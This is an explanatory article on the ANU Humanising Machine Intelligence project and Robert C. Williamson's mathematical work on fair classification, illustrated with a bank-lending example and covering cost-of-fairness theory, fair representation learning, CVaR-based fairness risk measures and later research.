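# Robert C. Williamson and the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University

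## What was the Humanising Machine Intelligence project, and what was Williamson's part in it?

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) was a research project on the ethics of artificial intelligence at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. The philosopher Seth Lazar led it at its start. Its members, who came from philosophy, computer science, law, sociology and political science, wanted to know which values people should build into machines that make or support decisions about other people, and who is entitled to choose those values. Robert C. Williamson, a machine learning theorist then at ANU, appeared with the project when it first bid for funding in 2018. Around the same time he published mathematical papers on one part of HMI's question, fairness between groups in automated decisions. The papers express this fairness as a quantity that a computer can minimise.

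### The bid and the launch

ANU's Grand Challenges scheme is a competition in which researchers from different disciplines propose joint work on a large problem. On 19 September 2018, four teams presented their ideas at a pitch night in Canberra, with funding available for one of them. HMI presented first, according to a blog post from the event, Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), which includes a picture of Williamson.

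HMI lost the ANU Grand Challenge to a plan to capture solar and wind energy in north-west Australia and export it to Asia. Higher Education Whisperer's *Zero-Carbon Energy for the Asia-Pacific Wins ANU Grand Challenge* (2018), a second post published four days after the first, named the winner. The vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, confirmed the result in ANU's *Annual Report 2018*.

The project still got its money. ANU's School of Philosophy announced a public launch for 9 August 2019, with Schmidt to open it and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, of Santa Clara University and Google, to give the keynote. In its launch statement, ANU said it was contributing more than 1.5 million Australian dollars a year for at least three years, or at least 4.5 million in total. The money came from the Grand Challenges scheme. ANU did not explain in that statement how a bid that had failed in September 2018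 received money from the same scheme a year later.

### What the project was for

HMI's founders started from the claim, in the project's statement of aims (ANU's *Humanising Machine Intelligence*), that machine intelligence "cannot be morally neutral". A system learns from data people select and pursues objectives people set, so a designer who ignores the moral questions still answers them, but carelessly. At the launch, Lazar described AI as a "decision technology" with a picture of the world and a set of goals, and argued that people need to be able to endorse both.

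ANU's publicity used the phrase "Australian values", which Lazar immediately qualified. Lazar pointed out that Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through voting, deliberation, public discussion and press scrutiny. The values in machines, Lazar argued, should be "democratically legitimate", with the same sort of backing.

A year later, ANU stated the idea more precisely in a call for PhD students. People use power justly if they use it to do the right things, but they use it legitimately only if they are also suitably responsive to the will of those they govern. For example, a welfare agency's software might pay exactly the right benefits to the right families, under rules that nobody outside the agency has ever seen or could contest. The agency may be acting justly, but it still falls short on legitimacy. On this view, even if somebody had a correct theory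 of fairness, that alone would not give anyone the right to build it into a public system.

In the same call for students, HMI promised systems that advance "values that we all endorse", which is hard to reconcile with Lazar's premise that Australians do not all endorse the same ones. A fair procedure can give legitimacy to a value that a large minority rejects. HMI's researchers evidently saw the problem, since they listed among their open questions "how do we decide how to decide which values to incorporate?"

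The researchers planned to work in three steps. The first, discovery, was to find out what existing systems do and what risks and opportunities they bring. The second, foundational step was to answer the questions in philosophy, social science and AI theory that stand in the way of building shared values into machines. The third was to design social structures as well as software. For online advertising, for example, they would first ask whether consumer protection law is adequate for targeted adverts, then what a fair distribution of people's attention would be, and only then try to build a better recommender system.

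The work fell under four themes:

- Automating Governance/Governing Automation dealt with the power that states and technology platforms exercise through data and AI, and with how that power could become just and legitimate.
- Personalisation dealt with systems that tailor news, adverts, prices and recommendations to each person, including the question whether insurers should personalise their premiums.
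- Algorithmic Ethics dealt with machines that act without a human decision in between, such as autonomous vehicles, and asked whether there is any general technical way to give them moral constraints.
- Human-AI Interaction dealt with the predictable ways in which people misuse or over-trust machines, and with the possibility that people lose moral skill by handing decisions over.

Williamson's fairness papers would fit most naturally under the governance theme, in which ANU promised to combine theoretical AI, political philosophy and law to design systems that "do not wrongfully discriminate".

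### What it produced, and who ran it later

By mid-2020 HMI had ten chief investigators (the Australian term for senior researchers who share responsibility for a funded project), nine research fellows and three PhD students. They met every week, alternating between a public seminar called Data, AI and Society and discussions of work in progress.

Much of HMI's early output was events and teaching. According to MINT Lab's *designing moral machine intelligence*, HMI held three sold-out public lectures and, in August 2019, a two-day workshop on morality and machine intelligence with ANU's 3A Institute. The same page announces a formal research agreement with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that develops ethical machine learning. According to ANU, two of the fellows, Alban Grastien and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, taught a computer science course that covered techniques for decision making under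 uncertainty and their moral and social implications, and three others prepared a course on philosophy, AI and society for the second half of 2021.

HMI's research papers covered a wide range of subjects. Lexing Xie, an ANU computer scientist who was directing HMI by 2023, chose several projects for a talk in Texas that year, advertised in UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023). In one, researchers analysed more than 100,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. They mapped the topics of these dilemmas and measured how much the strangers' verdicts differed. Another team built Smallset Timeline, a tool that draws the changes an analyst makes to a dataset as a kind of comic strip, so that later users can see what happened to the data before anyone trained a model on it.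 Neither project has much to do with the mathematics of fair classification, which was Williamson's subject and one strand of HMI's work.

In 2023, Xie counted more than forty faculty members, postdocs and PhD students, about twice as many as in 2020. Xie dated the initiative's formation to 2018, presumably counting from the bid, while the call for PhD students dates it to 2019. Lazar was still working under the HMI name in April 2022, when Dela Cruz (2022), in *ADM+S researchers awarded ARC Linkage Grant*, reported that a team led by Lazar had been awarded a three-year grant to study AI in insurance. Lazar now heads a separate group at ANU, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab, according to MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar*, and that lab's website hosts some of HMI's early pages. It is unclear whether HMI still operates.

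### Williamson's career and his documented role

Williamson trained as an electrical engineer in Queensland and joined ANU in 1990. He made his name in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a machine can infer from data and how reliably. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *Robert Williamson*, his best known contributions concern kernel machines. These methods treat data as points in a space of very many, even infinitely many, dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate classes that are hard to separate in the original measurements. He helped devise three widely used algorithms of this kind. The academy elected him a fellow in 2012.

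When HMI needed someone to argue for its large interdisciplinary bid, Williamson had already helped to win a far larger one. He recounts in his CV of May 2020, *Robert C. Williamson*, that he co-wrote the bid for NICTA, Australia's national research centre for information and communications technology, which grew to 700 people and received over 600 million dollars. He was the founding director of its Canberra laboratory, later led its machine learning group, and ran the organisation for the first half of 2015 while it merged with the national science agency, CSIRO. The merged body became Data61, where Williamson was chief scientist until 2017.

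In the same CV he writes that he has "refocussed" his efforts "onto the theoretical foundations of ethical machine learning". He left soon afterwards. Cyber Valley's *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen* announced his appointment to a chair in the foundations of machine learning systems at the University of Tübingen, in Germany, from spring 2021. His research group there gives April 2021 as its start date.

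There is little evidence of Williamson's part in HMI. The blog post from the pitch night shows his picture next to the bid, which suggests that he presented it or helped to, but does not establish that he wrote the proposal or what he was to do if it succeeded. ANU's launch announcement names Lazar and two other philosophers, Katie Steele and Colin Klein, but not Williamson. The call for PhD students says there were ten chief investigators but does not name them. One was the legal scholar Will Bateman, whose appointment Neilson (2020) reported in May of that year in *Law scholar named chief investigator of AI project*. Williamson's own CV from the same month lists his posts at ANU, his part in a school strategic plan and his committee work for conferences, but does not mention HMI.

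Williamson may well have been one of the other nine, but this is a guess. A professor who appears for a bid usually works on the project, and a CV written for readers abroad can leave out a lot. He was at ANU for less than two years after the launch, so he could not have taken part from Canberra for long.

The dates of his fairness papers are much firmer, and all of them fall before the launch. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) is the first version, completed in May 2017, of a study of how much a fairness requirement reduces accuracy. The published version, *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018), appeared at a conference in February 2018, seven months before the pitch night, and won the conference's award for best technical contribution. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) began a second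 line of work, on cleaning data so that whoever uses it cannot discriminate. The main paper in that line, *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019), is dated 27 January 2019. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019), on how to combine the losses of different groups into one number, was released as a preprint that same month and presented at a machine learning conference that June.

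HMI cannot have paid for the 2018 paper. The case of the two 2019 papers is a little less clear-cut, because they came out between the bid and the launch. By Xie's dating, the collective already existed then, and talk among colleagues may have influenced the papers. However, their title pages list ANU, Data61 and, for Menon, Google as affiliations, not HMI, and Williamson and Menon do not acknowledge HMI in their preprint. It is more likely that Williamson's work on fairness led him to the pitch night, since he had been working on the subject for well over a year by then.

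### The terms of fair classification, through one lender

The fairness papers share a small vocabulary, and a bank that decides on loans is enough to introduce it.

The bank knows certain things about each applicant, such as income, debts and employment history, which together are written X. It wants to predict a target Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. A classifier is a rule, learned from the records of past borrowers, that takes X and returns a decision Ŷ, which is 1 to grant the loan and 0 to refuse it.

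The bank makes a mistake if it refuses someone who would have repaid or lends to someone who defaults. A loss assigns a number to each mistake. If a default hurts the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer, the bank might set the loss at 0.8 for a bad loan, 0.2 for a wrongful refusal and zero for a correct decision. The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the whole population, and training a classifier ordinarily means searching for the rule with the lowest risk.

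With these two numbers, lending to an applicant who will repay with probability p has an expected loss of 0.8 × (1 − p), and refusing has an expected loss of 0.2 × p. Lending is therefore the better choice exactly when p is above 0.8. If wrongful refusals counted as much as defaults, the threshold would drop to 0.5. The two numbers are the simplest form of the "goals" that Lazar spoke of at the launch, and here the bank has set them to suit itself. An applicant would probably weigh the two mistakes differently.

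Now add a sensitive feature, a trait such as race or gender on which the decision should not unfairly depend. Let it divide 200 applicants into two groups of equal size, and suppose the bank's classifier gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 72 | 45 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default and get the loan | 4 | 10 |
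| Loans granted | 76 | 55 |

Whether the bank is fair depends on the criterion. Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the sensitive feature, which here means that both groups must get loans at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). The rates are 76% and 55%, so the bank fails. Equality of opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, makes the same comparison only among people who truly qualify: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B). Among those who would repay, 72 of 80 in group A and 45 of 50 in group B get loans. Both rates are 90%, so the bank passes.

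It also cannot easily satisfy both. To bring group B up to 76 loans, it would have to approve 21 more people. Only five of the people it turned away would repay, so at least 16 of the new borrowers would default. If it instead cut group A to 55 loans, it would refuse at least 17 people who would have repaid.

Subgroup risk, the average loss within each group, is a third way to read the same table. In group A the bank makes eight wrongful refusals and four bad loans, for a subgroup risk of 0.048. In group B it makes five wrongful refusals and ten bad loans, for a subgroup risk of 0.090. The overall risk is 0.069. A bank that looked only at that figure would not see that its rule's average loss is nearly twice as high in group B as in group A, even though equality of opportunity holds exactly.

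Menon and Williamson note in the 2017 version of their paper that leaving the sensitive feature out of the data does not by itself guard against discrimination. An address or a work history can carry much of the same information, so a classifier that never receives the applicant's race may still reproduce the pattern in the table.

Equality of opportunity depends on the records that define who "would repay", although it may seem the more sensible of the two requirements because it does not push the bank into loans that will fail. McNamara and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that conditioning on the target may be unsuitable when discrimination has affected the labels. If the bank's staff used to charge group B higher interest, and the higher payments pushed more of its members into default, then the bank partly caused the 50 in the table, and a classifier can meet the requirement perfectly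 while continuing the old unfairness.

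## How much accuracy does fairness cost?

To equalise its lending rates, the bank in the table would have to make loans that fail or turn away people who would repay. In their 2018 paper, Menon and Williamson asked how accurate a lender can be at a given level of fairness, and what the most accurate classifier looks like. Their theory assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities, so it describes a limit that no method can beat with the same data.

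### Fairness as a bad guess

Two existing measures show how far a classifier departs from demographic parity. The mean difference score subtracts one group's acceptance rate from the other's. The disparate impact factor divides one rate by the other. It comes from the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as suspect. The bank's acceptance rates of 76% and 55% give a difference of 0.21 and a ratio of 0.72.

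The paper's first step is to treat each decision as a guess about the applicant's group. Suppose somebody who sees only the bank's decisions guesses "group A" for every loan and "group B" for every refusal. The guess is wrong for the 24% of group A whom the bank refused and the 55% of group B whom it accepted, an average error of 39.5%. The mean difference score is 1 minus twice this error, or 0.21. Under perfect parity, the guesser would be wrong half the time. The disparate impact factor works in much the same way, but with unequal weights on the two kinds of wrong guess. For the 80% rule, the weights are 4/9 and 5/9 respectively, and the bank fails because its weighted error is 0.412, below the required 4/9, or about 0.444.

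The bank's own risk is also a weighted total of two kinds of mistake, which statisticians call a cost-sensitive risk. Fair classification then means keeping one such risk low, for predicting repayment, and another high, for guessing the group. A bank that lent only to group B would make the guesser wrong every time without being fair, so Menon and Williamson require that the opposite guess also do badly.

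### A threshold that moves from person to person

The second step is to find the classifier that minimises the first risk minus k times the second. The optimal rule is to accept an applicant when

(p − c) − k(q − d) > 0

where:

- p is the probability that someone with this applicant's features would repay;
- c is the ordinary threshold for lending, which the bank's losses fix (0.8 in the earlier example);
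- q is the probability that someone with these features belongs to the favoured group;
- d is the corresponding threshold for guessing the group, 0.5 for the mean difference score;
- k is the weight on fairness, and k = 0 gives back the ordinary rule.

The derivation is short. Accepting the applicant adds c(1 − p) to the expected loss, for the chance that the loan goes bad, and the fairness term subtracts k·d(1 − q), for the chance that the guess "group A" is wrong. Refusing adds (1 − c)p and subtracts k(1 − d)q. Accepting is better when its total is lower, and cancelling the common terms gives the rule above.

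Suppose c = d = 0.5, k = 0.3, and two applicants each have a 55% chance of repaying. Without the fairness term, the bank would accept both. The first has a record typical of the favoured group, with q = 0.8, and scores 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.04, so the bank refuses the loan. The second has q = 0.4, scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08, and gets the loan. The fairness term in effect raises the threshold to 0.59 for the first applicant and lowers it to 0.47 for the second, so the bank would lend to someone like the second applicant even with a 48% chance of repaying.

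The rule is therefore designed to treat equally creditworthy people differently. This seems hard to avoid, because if one group has better repayment prospects on the records, equal acceptance rates require unequal thresholds somewhere. Another defence of the rule is that the records behind p may already be biased against group B. But q measures resemblance to a group, so a member of group B whose address and job history look like group A's also faces the higher threshold, and is disadvantaged by a policy meant to help group B.

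If the bank may use actual group membership, q becomes 1 or 0 and this problem disappears. Every member of the favoured group then faces a threshold of 0.65, and everyone else faces one of 0.35. The unequal treatment is now explicit, and whether the law permits it is disputed.

The optimal rule for equality of opportunity is similar, but the correction multiplies p instead of adding to it. Also, q becomes the probability that someone who would repay belongs to the favoured group.

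The result also gives a simple method. The bank fits one model for p and another for q, for instance by logistic regression, and combines them. It can change k later without retraining either model. In the 2017 version, Menon and Williamson tried this on a German credit dataset, using whether a person was over 25 as the sensitive feature. Their method was generally competitive with an earlier one that builds a fairness constraint into training, and it had lower error at the higher levels of fairness. This was a small test on one dataset, and they left the effect of estimating p and q from limited data for later work.

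### Where the cost comes from

The third step is to calculate how much accuracy is lost to fairness. The loss comes entirely from people whose decision the fairness term changes, and each of them contributes the distance between p and c. The refused applicant above contributes 0.05. If a tenth of all applicants were like that one, and nobody else's decision changed, the bank's risk would rise by 0.005. Changing the decision for someone with a 95% chance of repaying would contribute nine times as much as changing it for that applicant.

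How many decisions flip, and how much accuracy the bank loses, depends on how closely p and q are related. If the people likely to repay are no more likely to belong to one group than the other, the most accurate classifier may already be fair enough, in which case the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy. At the other extreme, suppose that exactly half the applicants would repay, and that group A consists of exactly those applicants. Equal acceptance rates would then make the bank's decisions no more accurate than a coin toss. Between these extremes, the bank loses no accuracy by requiring only as much fairness as the most accurate classifier already achieves. Beyond that level, under the mean difference score, each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Menon and Williamson stress that this trade-off is inherent in the problem and doesn't come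 from the technique.

### Cleaning the data for a lender nobody trusts

All of this assumes that the bank wants to be fair. McNamara and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2019 paper and divided the work among three parties. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, holds the applicants' features and the sensitive feature, and converts each record into a cleaned version that hides group membership as far as possible. A data user, such as a bank, makes the decisions using only the cleaned records and its own data on who repaid. The bank may be indifferent to fairness or want to discriminate. A regulator, such as a government authority, oversees the arrangement and needs a guarantee that holds whatever the bank does.

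The producer wants the cleaned records to stay close to the originals, so that the data remain useful, but also wants even the best possible guesser to do badly at recovering a person's group from them. These aims conflict, so the paper proposes minimising the average distance between original and cleaned records, minus a weight times the best guesser's risk. The producer does not need to know who repaid, which a bank may regard as confidential, and one cleaned dataset can serve several users.

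Under this arrangement, the best combination of accuracy and fairness available to an honest bank can get worse, because the bank has to work from cleaned records. The paper calls the size of this loss the cost of mistrust. It is never negative, and it is zero when the cleaning merges only people who would have received the same decision under Menon and Williamson's rule.

A toy example in the paper has two equally common types of applicant, whose chances of belonging to the sensitive group are 0.6 and 0.4. Both thresholds are 0.5 and the fairness weight is 1. The producer cleans the data by giving everyone an identical record. If the two types repay with probability 0.7 and 0.9, the optimal rule accepts both before and after the cleaning, so the cost is zero. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, the rule refuses the first type and accepts the second before the cleaning. Afterwards the bank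 cannot tell them apart and refuses everyone, at a cost of 0.05.

In return, the regulator gets a limit on how much anyone using the cleaned data can discriminate. Let r be the chance that a given cleaned record belongs to the sensitive group, and π that group's share of the population. The largest possible gap in acceptance rates between the groups is 1 minus the average, over all records, of the smaller of r/π and (1 − r)/(1 − π). In the toy example, a hostile bank with the original data could create a gap of 20 percentage points by accepting only the first type, but it could create no gap if the records were identical. A similar formula bounds the ratio of acceptance rates, but that guarantee is much more fragile because it depends on the most revealing record instead of the average.

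The producer can also put an upper limit on the cost of mistrust without seeing any repayment data. If similar people have similar chances of repaying and of belonging to the group, this cost is at most a constant times the average distance between original and cleaned records. Cleaning can also make two similar people's records very different, so a bank that treats similar records similarly may treat those two people differently. The paper bounds how often this happens by the share of records that the cleaning changes a lot.

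McNamara and colleagues used two standard datasets in their experiments. One contained census records of 32,561 people, with gender as the sensitive feature. The other contained 7,214 criminal cases from Broward County, Florida, with African-American ethnicity as the sensitive feature. They trained one neural network to clean the records and another to guess the group, using 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. In both datasets, giving fairness more weight distorted the records more and lowered the ceiling on discrimination. They did not train a classifier to predict income or reoffending, so the experiments show the direction of the trade-off but not how much accuracy a real user would lose. The ceilings also depended on the second network's estimates, and a hostile user with a better model might exceed them.

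### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Some of the most recent work assumes the trade-off exists and tries to measure it. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error that any classifier could achieve at each level of fairness, building on threshold rules like those Menon and Williamson derived. The estimate requires only each person's class probability and group. On synthetic data, an image dataset and the same census data, its error curve lay below those of the existing methods tested, except one that aims at a different lower bound. Many of those methods also fell short of the best possible accuracy even without a fairness requirement, so some of the accuracy loss that practitioners blame on fairness probably comes from their algorithms.

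The unavoidable loss of accuracy varies a great deal. According to *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), fairness reduces accuracy less when people's class probabilities cluster near the fairest threshold. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that demographic parity and related criteria tend to reduce accuracy, while criteria that equalise error rates often reduce it little or not at all. The bank in the table fits this pattern. However, Sharma and colleagues also draw a trade-off curve for equality of opportunity, so equalising error rates can still reduce accuracy.

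*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence against a general trade-off, from a study of American property tax covering 26 million house sales in 2,844 counties. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, usually from sparse data, and their estimates tend to be too close to the average. Owners of cheap homes therefore pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little, so the same defect makes the assessments both inaccurate and unfair.

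When the researchers gave a simple model more facts about each property, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. They then added public census data on neighbourhoods to existing assessments. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved in both accuracy and fairness, and nine showed a trade-off.

These results are compatible with Menon and Williamson's theory. The limit in their theory applies to a fixed set of features, and new data can change it. Most assessors could also do much better with what they have, and Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs may be more common among agencies closer to the limit. Smith and colleagues also define fairness differently. By their definition, a perfectly accurate property assessment is perfectly fair, whereas a perfectly accurate prediction of repayment still violates demographic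 parity whenever the groups repay at different rates.

A deeper objection is that a bank measures accuracy against its records, which past discrimination may have distorted, as with group B's higher interest rates. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes a test in which researchers relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative before training. Even weak bias of this kind could have a sizeable effect on the model's fairness, and the effect was considerably larger than that of having too few group members in the data.

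Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) go further in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* by measuring accuracy in a hypothetical fair world, where the sensitive feature has no causal effect on the outcome. In that world the target and the sensitive feature are independent, the condition under which Menon and Williamson's trade-off disappears. In simulations and on US mortgage data, classifiers trained on records adjusted to approximate such a world were fair without losing predictive performance.

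The result depends on Leininger and colleagues' explicit assumption that differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. If that is true, there is a good case for judging a classifier by the adjusted records. But a bank that lent on that basis today would still see defaults at the actual rate, and its accuracy score would no longer show that cost.

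## How do fairness risk measures work?

Menon and Williamson's 2018 rule compares two groups by how often a lender accepts their members. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon compared any number of groups by their subgroup risks, which measure how serious the classifier's mistakes are in each group. Ordinary training minimises the average of these risks. They replaced that average with a summary that is higher when the risks are unequal.

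They acknowledge that the mathematics comes from finance and that, to their knowledge, only its use for fairness is new. In the published version they thank Katie Steele, one of the philosophers ANU named at HMI's launch, for discussions. This gives the paper at least a personal link to the project, although its funding came from the Australian Research Council and Data61.

### From one average to several

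Williamson and Menon call a classifier perfectly fair if all its subgroup risks are equal. By this definition, the bank in the earlier table is unfair. Its subgroup risks are 0.048 and 0.090, with a mean of 0.069.

The size of the unfairness depends on the loss. If every mistake counted the same, the bank's subgroup risks would be its error rates, 12% and 15%, and the groups would look much closer. Williamson and Menon say the loss should capture everything that matters about the problem except fairness.

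Nobody can guarantee exact equality from a limited sample, so they aim for risks that are both low and close together. The classifier should minimise

mean of the subgroup risks + λ × spread of the subgroup risks

where λ sets how much the spread matters. One obvious measure of spread is the standard deviation. For two groups of equal size this is half the gap between them, or 0.021 for the bank. With λ = 1, the bank scores 0.069 + 0.021 = 0.090.

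### Seven axioms

There are many other ways to measure spread, and some have bad side effects. Williamson and Menon therefore list seven properties that the combined score should have, and call any score with all seven a fairness risk measure:

- **Convexity:** if one set of subgroup risks is a blend of two others, its score is no higher than the same blend of their scores.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every subgroup risk doubles the score, so counting losses in cents instead of dollars does not change which classifier wins.
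- **Monotonicity:** if no group's risk goes up, the score does not go up.
- **Lower semicontinuity:** a technical condition that avoids trouble with limits.
- **Translation invariance:** adding the same amount to every group's risk adds that amount to the score.
- **Aversity:** unequal risks score worse than equal risks with the same mean.
- **Law invariance:** the score depends on how the risks are distributed, and not on which group bears which risk.

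In an appendix to the preprint, Williamson and Menon say that only positive homogeneity could be relaxed without causing problems.

The first five axioms define a coherent risk measure, which Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999 for judging financial positions. An investor faces different losses in different possible futures and wants one number to summarise them. A classifier produces different losses in different groups, so someone who did not know which group they would belong to would face the same kind of gamble. With aversity added, every such measure is the mean plus a measure of deviation, by a theorem of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev, and each deviation measure belongs to exactly one risk measure. This is the "mean plus spread" recipe again, and it lets fairness researchers use measures that financial mathematicians have already studied.

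Convexity prevents somebody from making a classifier look fairer just by dividing the population more finely and adding up the scores of the parts. It also helps with training. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a computer that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point and does not get stuck in a smaller dip. If each subgroup risk is convex in the classifier's parameters, and the fairness risk measure is both convex and monotonic, the combined score is convex too.

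Without monotonicity, the bank could improve its score by harming some people and helping no one. Suppose it uses the standard deviation with a heavy penalty, λ = 2, so its score is 0.069 + 2 × 0.021 = 0.111. If it then turns away 21 more people in group A who would have repaid, group A's risk rises from 0.048 to 0.090, the same as the other group's, and the bank's score improves from 0.111 to 0.090.

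The standard-deviation measure is convex for every positive λ, because the standard deviation of a blend is never larger than the blend of the standard deviations. Williamson and Menon mistakenly state in Remark 9, in both the preprint and the published version, that it fails convexity. It can, however, fail monotonicity. By a test in the same theorem, a measure is monotonic only if the penalty never exceeds the distance from the mean to the largest subgroup risk. With two groups of equal size, the standard-deviation measure passes up to λ = 1 and fails above it. If the worse-off group makes up nine tenths of the population, the limit drops to one third.

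The mistake is understandable, because losing monotonicity can also make the training problem non-convex. With λ = 2 and two equal groups, the score is 1.5 times the larger risk minus 0.5 times the smaller one. The minus sign turns the smaller risk's convex curve into a concave one. Doubts about heavy standard-deviation penalties are therefore justified, but for a different reason from the one the paper gives.

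### Conditional value at risk

Williamson and Menon recommend conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst part of a distribution of losses. Its level α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the distribution to leave out. CVaR averages the worst half at α = 0.5 and the worst tenth at α = 0.9. In symbols, it is E(Z | Z > q), where Z is the subgroup risk and a share α of the distribution is at or below q.

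Take four groups of equal size and two classifiers with these subgroup risks:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| Classifier B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.250 | 0.270 |

Ordinary training picks A, which has the lower mean. CVaR picks B, because the worst two groups average 0.27 under B and 0.325 under A. The choice switches at an α of about 0.21. Three of the four groups do worse under B, so the only reason to prefer it is the improvement for group 4.

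CVaR does not require equal risk across groups, either. A classifier with a risk of 0.28 in every group would be perfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's definition, but its CVaR would be 0.28, which is worse than B's. This ranking seems right, since B is at least as good for every group, but it means that a perfectly fair classifier can score worse than one that is not perfectly fair.

Sorting the groups anew at every step of training would be awkward. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids it:

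CVaR_α(Z) = min over ρ of { ρ + E[Z − ρ]₊ / (1 − α) }

Here [Z − ρ]₊ is the amount by which a subgroup risk exceeds a cut-off ρ, or zero if it does not. For classifier A with ρ = 0.25, only group 4 exceeds the cut-off, by 0.15. The average excess over the four groups is 0.0375. Dividing this by 0.5 gives 0.075, and adding the cut-off gives a total of 0.325. Cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.40 give higher totals, 0.35 and 0.40. A computer can search for the best cut-off and classifier together, and the problem stays convex if the subgroup risks are convex.

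In the version for real data, Williamson and Menon give every group the same weight, so a group with 50 members counts as much as one with 50,000. They mention that users could choose other weights.

The two ends of the scale correspond to principles of justice. As α approaches 1, only the largest subgroup risk counts, in line with John Rawls's maximin principle, which puts the worst-off first. As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the plain average, in line with John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, or here of belonging to any group. In a footnote to the published version, Williamson and Menon cite a 2005 study of people's attitudes by Traub and colleagues, in which a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's fitted the data best. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts maximin with the parity-based criteria that dominate the field, which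 compare groups regardless of how well the worst-off group does.

The formula for a finite number of equal groups (equations 23 and 24) contains a second slip. It averages the largest nα of the n subgroup risks instead of the largest n(1 − α). The two agree at α = 0.5, so the example above would not reveal the problem. At α = 0.75, the printed formula averages the worst three groups and gives classifier A a CVaR of 0.267. The correct value is 0.40, the risk of the worst group alone. The printed formula also becomes the plain average as α approaches 1, which contradicts the Rawlsian limit on the same page. The published version repeats the error, which also recurs where Williamson and Menon compare their method with others. The formula they minimise in their experiments has 1 − α in the right place, so the slip should not affect their results.

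With only two equally weighted groups, CVaR equals the mean plus α/(1 − α) times the standard deviation until α reaches 0.5, and from then on it equals the larger subgroup risk. Its penalty therefore stops growing at the point beyond which the bank would gain by refusing good customers in group A. However, CVaR does not discourage those refusals when α is 0.5 or higher, because the bank scores 0.090 with or without them. At α = 0.25, they would raise its score from 0.076 to 0.090.

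CVaR also connects the paper to Williamson's earlier work. In 2000 he and three colleagues published the ν-SVM, a version of the support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes. Others later showed that the ν-SVM minimises a CVaR over individual examples. The ν-SVM therefore treats every person as a separate group, in the terms of *Fairness risk measures*.

### The experiments

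Williamson and Menon tested CVaR on a synthetic dataset with two features, from a 2018 paper by Michele Donini and colleagues, and on the UCI Adult data, the census records that McNamara and colleagues also used. In the Adult data, the sensitive feature was gender. They trained linear classifiers for each α from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1, using 100 random splits of the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. As α rose, the classifiers became less accurate and the gap between the groups shrank, as the theory predicts.

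By their formula, however, every α from 0.5 to 0.9 sets the same target when there are two groups, so the nine settings amount to five. Neither dataset tests the method with many groups, where it should be most useful.

Williamson and Menon also compared CVaR with an ordinary support vector machine and with the method of Donini and colleagues, which builds a fairness constraint into training. In the preprint, they measured fairness by equality of opportunity, which Donini's method is designed to control, and called CVaR's results generally "competitive". In the published version, they instead measured the average subgroup risk and the gap between subgroup risks, and reported "relatively favourable tradeoffs" for suitable α. The second comparison favours CVaR more, because it uses almost the same quantities that CVaR training minimises. They acknowledge that the two methods have different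 aims.

Both comparisons use a single split and appear only as plots, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable any advantage is. The published measurements also use the smooth loss from training rather than the share of wrong decisions, which would matter more to an applicant. Williamson and Menon also tested a continuous sensitive feature, a census weighting variable that put nearly every person in a separate group. A high α made the classifier's scores more alike across people. This shows that the method runs with a continuous feature, but census weight is not a trait for which people need protection from discrimination. Williamson and Menon say that more extensive experiments are needed.

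### Later work

Darinka Dentcheva and Xiangyu Tian have run the largest tests since then. In *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk* (2025), they used coherent risk measures, including a mix of CVaR and the mean, to combine the risks of several classes. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (2026), they extended the method to many overlapping groups, such as combinations of sex and race.

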